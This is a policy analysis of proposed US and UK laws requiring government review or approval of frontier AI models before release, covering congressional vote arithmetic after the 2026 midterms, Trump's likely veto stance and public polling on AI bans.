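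Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) correctly reported that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

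CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the framework in early August but had given no details. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The framework's text was still not public, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments.

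Conner's description may be accurate even though the order disclaims licensing. The government had already used powers that predate the order to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that declined a voluntary review would have to consider whether officials might do the same to its next model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress look at how that episode affects companies' compliance. It also points out that the review will have gaps if a major developer stays out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

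Legislators have no formal role in this system, and a later President could end it by signing an order. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office.

### Bills that lapse in January

Every federal bill described so far belongs to the 119th Congress or an earlier one. A bill lapses if it has not become law when its Congress ends, even if one house has passed it. After the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills, with new numbers and new lists of cosponsors, and start again in committee. They can also change the text, so the definitions and defaults in a 2027 bill may differ from those in the 2026 bill of the same name.

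A bill could still pass in the remaining weeks. Congress has to deal with government funding by 11 December and finish the annual defence bill, with limited floor time for anything else, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026). An AI measure would most likely pass as an amendment to the funding or defence bill. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that some Democrats feared such a move, because Republicans might use the session to push through a bill of their own choosing. The candidates were the FRONTIER Act and a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating, though they seemed far from agreement.

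### The votes after the midterms

Democrats won both houses on 3 November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), put them at 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. On those figures, and if every Democrat supported a bill and every member voted, its sponsors would need this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
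|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 34 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 12 |

The first two steps look achievable for some kind of AI bill. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported. Overriding a veto would require about a fifth of House Republicans and more than a quarter of Senate Republicans to vote against their own President.

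Democrats may not vote together either. Very different kinds of Democrat won in different places, so the party won "with little consensus" on AI (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the top of the party's agenda "on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). She did not say who would lift the pause. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, will strongly influence what reaches the floor, and he had kept his distance from the data-centre moratorium.

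### Whether Trump would sign

Trump's public statements give the bills' sponsors little encouragement. In September the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development and federal legislation. Trump dismissed their call, saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*) and complaining of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). Two weeks later he and company leaders signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)).

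Trump's allies have argued for leaving the decision to slow down to companies. The investor David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, and Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop instead of asking for regulation. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports both remarks. They are fair criticism of a company that warns of disaster and carries on, but they do not address the Sanders–Casar argument that a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals.

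Trump posted a single word, "VETO", on election night, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). He was responding to the prospect of a Democratic Congress and did not mention AI.

The most optimistic forecast made after the election came from the newsletter Transformer. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with "mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models", to pass in the first few months of 2027. Hashim reasoned that Republicans would now defy the President more easily, that members of Congress had less to fear from the industry's campaign money, and that companies would soften their opposition because the next President might be a Democrat. Hashim thought Trump might then sign a bill that was unthinkable a year earlier, because he hates losing,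 but cautioned that "with Trump, nothing is certain".

Morrison Foerster, also a law firm, thought comprehensive AI legislation unlikely and expected Congress to turn to hearings and other oversight. WilmerHale expected both oversight and a sharp rise in legislative activity, with AI at the top of the agenda in January. It advised companies to prepare for questions about how they test models before release. Oversight is the safest part of the forecast because committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the President's approval. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of the investigations that members have promised.

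Hashim argues persuasively that a bill could reach the President's desk, but the argument then depends on Trump changing his mind. He might accept an approval gate run by the Commerce Department, which would give his own appointees power over the AI companies, more easily than a rule requiring Congress to vote on each model. Sponsors could also put the measure in a spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto. He could also let the bill become law without signing it, by taking no action for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. Legislators who want Congress to keep the final decision face the hardest negotiation, and may have to choose between an agency gate in 2027 and a congressional one under a later President.

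Pressure from the companies may help a bill pass, though perhaps a mild one. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 1 December 2026) reported that Amodei had proposed legislation to slow advanced AI development. Safety experts replied that his proposal would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar repeated his call for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control".

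### The odds for a private member's bill

Alex Sobel's private member's bill in the British Parliament is less likely to pass than most of the American bills. A full session usually has well over a hundred private members' bills. A few per cent become law in a poor session, and somewhat more than one in ten in an unusually good one. Seven passed in the long session of 2019–21, and 24 in 2022–23.

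Ten Minute Rule bills like Sobel's have a lower success rate. Most private member's bills that pass have sponsors who came near the top of an annual ballot, which gives their bills priority over Ten Minute Rule bills on the 13 Fridays set aside for debate. A bill that the House does not reach can go forward without debate, but a single MP, often a government whip, can block it by shouting "object". Only about 60 Ten Minute Rule bills have become law since 1945, although MPs propose dozens in a typical session. Any private member's bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses, as in Congress.

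Nearly all the bills that succeed have at least the government's acquiescence. Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder in 1965 and legalised abortion in 1967 through private members' bills, but the government, though officially neutral, gave both bills extra parliamentary time. Burnham's government has called Sobel's bill the wrong approach. The bill could still matter if ministers later copied parts of it, such as the duty on developers to take precautions against dangerous skills, into a bill of their own.

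### Polls on approval and bans

Few polls have asked directly about approval before release. One is a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults, which ControlAI commissioned in January 2025. It found that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 60% would support outlawing the development of AI models "smarter than human".

The Future of Life Institute's American poll surveyed about 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. The 64% who opposed building superhuman AI before it is proven safe and controllable also included people who thought nobody should ever build it. Both polls came from groups that campaign for a ban, and neither question mentioned a downside, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. People tend to agree that a product should be safe when a pollster doesn't mention any drawbacks.

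A 2026 question did include a tradeoff, though it asked about slowing down rather than approval or a ban. In results that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% of the US electorate wanted the country to slow down for safety, even if that let China take the lead. This makes it less likely that the earlier majorities existed only because the questions mentioned no tradeoff.

Strong majority support for an AI bill does not necessarily decide how people vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of respondents in a *New York Times*/Siena poll before the midterms named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. A legislator who opposed a popular AI bill might therefore lose very little support.

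These polls also give almost no evidence about whether people want legislators to decide. A respondent who wants developers to prove safety might be happy for an agency, a panel of scientists or a court to judge the proof. Legislators would have to vote to create a ban on superintelligence, and under the Sanders–Casar bill or Sobel's draft they would have to vote again to lift it. Supporters of a ban may therefore accept a legislative decision without having thought about it. But someone who wants a ban "until it is proven safe" may well want scientists to decide when it ends, and might be alarmed to learn that a simple majority of politicians could end it earlier.

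The little evidence on who should judge AI systems favours experts. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, roughly seven in ten said that independent experts should test AI systems for safety. But a person could want experts to test a model and Congress to decide whether to allow it. Congress's approval rating has rarely risen above a third since 2010, which gives campaigners a reason to avoid asking whether it should decide. A useful poll would describe a finished model with known benefits and a disputed risk, then ask whether the company, a federal agency or Congress should decide on its release.
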